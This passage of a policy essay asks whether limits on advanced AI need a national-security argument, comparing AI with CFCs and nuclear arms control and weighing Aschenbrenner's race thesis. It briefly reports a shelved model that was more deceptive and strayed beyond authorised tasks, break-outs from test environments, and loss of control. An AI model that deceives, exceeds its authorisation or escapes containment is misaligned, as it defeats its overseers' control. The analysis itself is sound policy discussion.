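Companies have also restrained themselves. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. This is close to an ordinary manufacturer's reason for holding back a faulty product. The fault also made the model worse for customers,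 so commercial interest and caution both favoured shelving it.

Anthropic gave up more, because its decision concerned a model that did not yet exist. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a case of early action. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

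The delay may have very little effect on the technology. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors have made no matching promise. OpenAI released a successor to its shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Anthropic expects to start its training run in January.

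## Does AI risk resemble the cases that needed a security argument?

A company that delays a model while its competitors carry on risks falling behind, as does a government that stops testing weapons while its rivals continue. Senators worried about this risk when they voted on the test ban and chemical weapons, but hardly at all over the ozone layer. AI policy may therefore need a security argument if governments think about AI as they thought about weapons rather than refrigerants.

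### Why a security argument may be needed

Governments see advanced AI as a source of power. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose technology that improves perception, prediction and decision-making in both armed forces and civilian life. An official who sees AI this way will ask how any limit would affect the country's position against its rivals, and may be able to block the limit until someone answers.

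In 2026, an objection about rivalry with China apparently delayed and weakened even a voluntary check on AI. In May, President Trump made a last-minute decision to postpone his order on assessing models before release. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a report that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had opposed the order. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that". He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

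Sacks, however, is a technology investor, not a defence official, and allies of AI companies make the same argument. A political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and a venture capital firm has raised more than $125 million and says that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Satisfying the Pentagon, as Kennedy satisfied the Joint Chiefs, would not necessarily satisfy Sacks or these allies.

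Security agencies also have resources that regulators lack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, has a budget of $10 million. Ferguson says this is less than a senior researcher at a top company earns. Intelligence agencies have far more money. They also collect information about foreign programmes, which a civilian regulator would need to judge whether a rival was keeping an agreement. This is a good reason to involve the agencies, but it does not show that anyone has to present AI as a threat to national survival. Congress could give a civilian regulator more money and tell the agencies to advise it.

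Some of the harms people fear from AI are security matters however they are framed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses bioterrorism, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI as parts of national security. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* points out that measures a state takes to protect itself can also protect others. If the United States makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it also becomes harder for terrorists to get them. The article suggests that national measures could lead to international ones, since states first gave up biological weapons for their own reasons and then negotiated a convention. That precedent applies less well to AI, because the United States had decided that it could manage without biological weapons, and few American officials think that about AI.

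### Aschenbrenner's argument for a race

The same security language can also support developing AI faster. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on superintelligence. He wrote in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. It could matter as much as the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms or finished models.

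He also thinks developers may need to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control their systems. He argues that a country would have time for this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that understood the danger would also see how much it could gain from the technology, and could break out of the treaty too quickly for others to respond. He therefore thinks the democracies should get ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else.

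Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control helps to show what this pessimism assumes. Suppose that a secret programme costs 1 and has a 15% chance of success in each period, that the two rivals together save 10 by avoiding a race, and that a cheater who gets the weapon gains 80. The cheater's expected gain is 15% of 80, minus 1, which is 11. This is more than the 10 it could lose at most, so no deal is possible even if the other side is certain to detect every programme that has not yet succeeded. If both governments think the race itself could destroy them, and put the saving at 20, a detection rate of about 47% is enough for a deal. Aschenbrenner is confident that the prize is enormous, while his critics think he underestimates how much the race would harm the winner.

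#### The reply from Sears's theory

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, applies Nathan Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay. The post counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity", and argues that Aschenbrenner presents China rather than the technology as the danger. On this reading, the essay helps create the race it describes, because governments that accept its argument will treat every delay as a risk to national survival.

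The post's best argument is that the promised slowdown may not happen, because a security establishment may keep racing even without a close competitor. Supporters would have to persuade the government that falling behind could be fatal in order to win the lead, then persuade the same government that it could safely wait in order to use the lead for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and Americans in the Cold War believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist.

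The author also argues that Aschenbrenner's military claim could support restraint. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival that expected another country to build it would have a reason to attack first. Both countries might then prefer that nobody build it. Nobody yet has superintelligence to give up, whereas in 1946 the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not.

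Readers of the post raised several objections. Its author had called a national framing dangerous by definition, because Sears's term "macrosecuritization failure" includes a failure to deal with the threat. One reader replied that a definition cannot prove facts about the world. The author conceded that the wording was poor and the definition slippery, and said the case rested on Sears's historical studies. Another reader objected that the post had not shown that governments would accept a humanity framing for AI. A third thought that Aschenbrenner and his critics really disagreed about the technology, because he expects a country with a good lead to work out how to control superintelligence within months.

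One reader objected that, with Trump likely to return to office, national security officials might be the only people able to persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously. Later events give this argument some support, as an intelligence official now leads the administration's checks on American models. They give less support to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a determined security response. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that the government loosened export controls.

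The historical record supports the post's criticism of Aschenbrenner better than it supports the post's alternative, because a humanity framing has not yet led rivals to give up something they considered vital.

### Sears on AI

The third case in Sears's dissertation was AI, beginning in 2014. Belfield's *Nathan Sears* lists it among the issues on which he thought the great powers had failed to agree that humanity was in danger. Sears died in March 2023, two months before leading scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction and eight months before the Bletchley summit, so he was judging a campaign that had hardly started.

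His three variables still give a mixed forecast. The first, the balance of power between the United States and China, is unsettled, which in his theory favours a national framing. The second is domestic actors. Companies and defence institutions have strong reasons to talk about rivalry, although many AI company employees have asked for a way to slow down. The third, leaders' beliefs, has changed the most. Trump created a much more demanding system of checks within four months of postponing the voluntary review.

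But that system is American, and Sears's test is whether the great powers agree. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that few of them take part in joint international assessments of the most serious risks, so AI still fails his test.

### Has talk of a race lowered safety standards?

Aschenbrenner's critics mostly warn about the harm a security framing could do. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that it has already done harm by giving AI developers an excuse to discard safety standards that engineers established during the nuclear arms race.

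Their main historical figure is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr held that experts should measure a risk and that society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers now express such limits as numerical requirements for a system. On one common scale, a safety function at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the loosest level at most once in ten.

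Khlaaf and West find no such numbers in the AI companies' frameworks. A developer may promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or stating an acceptable probability. Khlaaf and West also object to how companies use the term "safety case", which traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They argue that talk of a race with China makes these looser standards seem patriotic, and that the standards lead to military systems that fail more often and give adversaries new ways to attack.

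Starr's career is useful evidence against the idea that rivalry forces governments to lower their standards, because he developed his methods during a far more dangerous arms race. But the article does not isolate the effect of arms-race talk. AI companies would have commercial reasons to prefer loose standards even if China were not a rival. Nuclear engineers could estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody has comparable records for a model that deceives its developers. Khlaaf and West treat such dangers as speculative. That view is harder to defend after the break-outs from test environments that Jacobs complained about in 2026.

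Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who are also safety specialists, offer a partial reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They agree that AI safety cases depart from established practice. They write that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it did not crash in tests, yet AI safety cases tend to rely on tests of a finished model. They attribute much of this to AI researchers misunderstanding the method, and try to correct the misunderstanding with a worked example covering deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, closer work with safety engineers could raise standards even before anyone defeats the arms-race argument.

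A writer can argue from national security without supporting an AI race. Khlaaf and West themselves argue partly on these grounds, since they want stricter standards because unreliable AI would weaken American defence. Ferguson starts from the rivalry with China and ends by calling for détente and AI arms control.

### AI against the historical conditions

Scoring AI on the seven conditions from the historical comparison gives a more specific answer than asking whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons. The scores describe the most capable systems in late 2026, as seen from Washington.

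| Condition | CFCs, 1987 | Nuclear tests, 1963 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gain from acting alone | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Low military value | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Detectable without exposing secrets | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Harm visible to voters | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
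| Existing legal power | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

A specialised or less capable model can do many of the jobs people want from AI, much as other propellants could replace CFCs in spray cans. But it won't satisfy a government or company that wants to have the most capable system. The 1963 test ban allowed nuclear testing to continue underground. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to continue the research with less danger, for example by keeping risky models in secure facilities. As in 1963, that could make a limit acceptable, but the competition would continue.

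AI resembles both CFCs and nuclear tests in having few producers. Ferguson counts about five serious competitors, perhaps only two and at most a dozen, in the two countries that matter most. But a finished model, unlike a CFC plant, can be copied onto a hard drive, and anyone who steals it can run it without the facilities, the scientists or most of the money needed to develop it.

*Gain from acting alone.* The United States expected to benefit from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. A country that stops its own companies from releasing models that help criminals also benefits immediately. If the danger is that someone somewhere loses control of a superintelligent system, the leading country can delay the danger by stopping but cannot remove it. People who most fear their own country's developers will expect a much larger gain from stopping alone than people who most fear China's.

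AI differs from CFCs most in its military value. It also differs from nuclear testing, because the superpowers gave up one way of testing bombs but kept the bombs. A limit on AI capabilities would restrict the source of power itself, as the Baruch Plan would have done. Most of AI's value is civilian, however. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that for this reason scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole. But wide civilian use does not make a technology easier to restrain, as fossil fuels show.

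*Detectability.* Very large data centres and shipments of advanced chips are hard to hide, and several of the works that Hatz reviews compare chips to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. But inspectors can't tell what a data centre is training just from knowing that it exists, and if they looked more closely they could learn commercial and military secrets. Reuel and Singer (2025) conclude in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that verification methods and shared protocols are suitable areas for rivals to work on together. If that work succeeds, this score could improve even if nobody changes how they talk about AI.

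*Visible harm.* Ferguson says Americans are turning against AI before feeling most of its effects, and cites a poll in which 76% wanted regulation. Data centres are visible, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects in 2025, but an AI catastrophe has not happened. In this respect, AI is closer to fallout from nuclear tests, which frightened people who could not identify a victim, than to an ordinary product scandal.

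The Environmental Protection Agency could ban CFC sprays under a law it already had. The United States has export controls and some emergency powers that apply to AI, but no comparable agency, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create one. But other industries have built strong oversight without a foreign threat. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, all American nuclear utilities joined a body that inspects their plants.

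By this rough count, AI matches atomic energy in 1946 on three conditions and each of the two successful cases on two, but changing a single score would alter the order. The military column matters more than the total. AI developers are mostly private firms selling to the public, so governments can regulate them as they regulated chemical companies. But when a limit would reduce national power, the politics look more like those of 1946 or 1963.

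Unlike the technologies in all of these cases, such as refrigerants and bombs, AI could act against the people who made it or help to design its successor. Because its makers might lose control of it, even the winner of a race to build it would have reason to fear the result.

### Two intermediate positions

#### Safety first, security later

Campaigners could use health and safety arguments to get action started, then security arguments to win the consent of officials who worry about rivals. Kennedy did much the same for the test ban, using health arguments with parents and security arguments with senators.

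To show that limits on AI need a security argument, supporters of that view would have to name the people whose consent is missing and show that the argument changes their minds. Records of private meetings would be better evidence than speeches, since nearly every AI bill now mentions national security. Supporters would also have to show that the argument wins consent to limits on American developers, not just to more export controls.

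They would also have to weigh the concessions needed to win support. The Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban in return for more underground testing. For AI, the concession might be an exemption for military and intelligence systems, like the one in the European Union's AI Act. If the most dangerous systems moved into exempt programmes, the law would resemble a test ban that allowed tests in the atmosphere. The order of June 2026 shows the risk of making concessions, because Trump agreed to it only after officials had weakened it.

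#### Humanity without the nation

The other position is to present AI as a danger to the human species without appealing to national security. Chinese and Western scientists come close to this in their statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* finds that they warn of catastrophic risks to humanity but call for research and international governance rather than emergency powers.

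Supporters of this position would have to show that leaders in both Washington and Beijing believe the warning and would accept a real loss of advantage to act on it. The response to climate change after Toronto shows that leaders can believe a warning without accepting such a loss. Hatz reports an argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting nuclear weapons. A humanity framing for AI would need to create a similar sense of shared vulnerability before a disaster did.

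It may also be impossible to keep national security out of the case for restraining AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. That would use countries' fears for their own security to prevent a danger to everyone, but sabotaging a data centre could start a war.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether people want to protect their nation or humanity matters less than what they see as the threat. A government that fears losing control of AI can limit its own developers to protect its citizens, which also benefits other countries. A government that mainly fears China has a reason to let those developers go faster. If this is right, campaigners could use a national security argument without encouraging a race, provided that officials still see the technology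 as the danger when someone tells them China is catching up.
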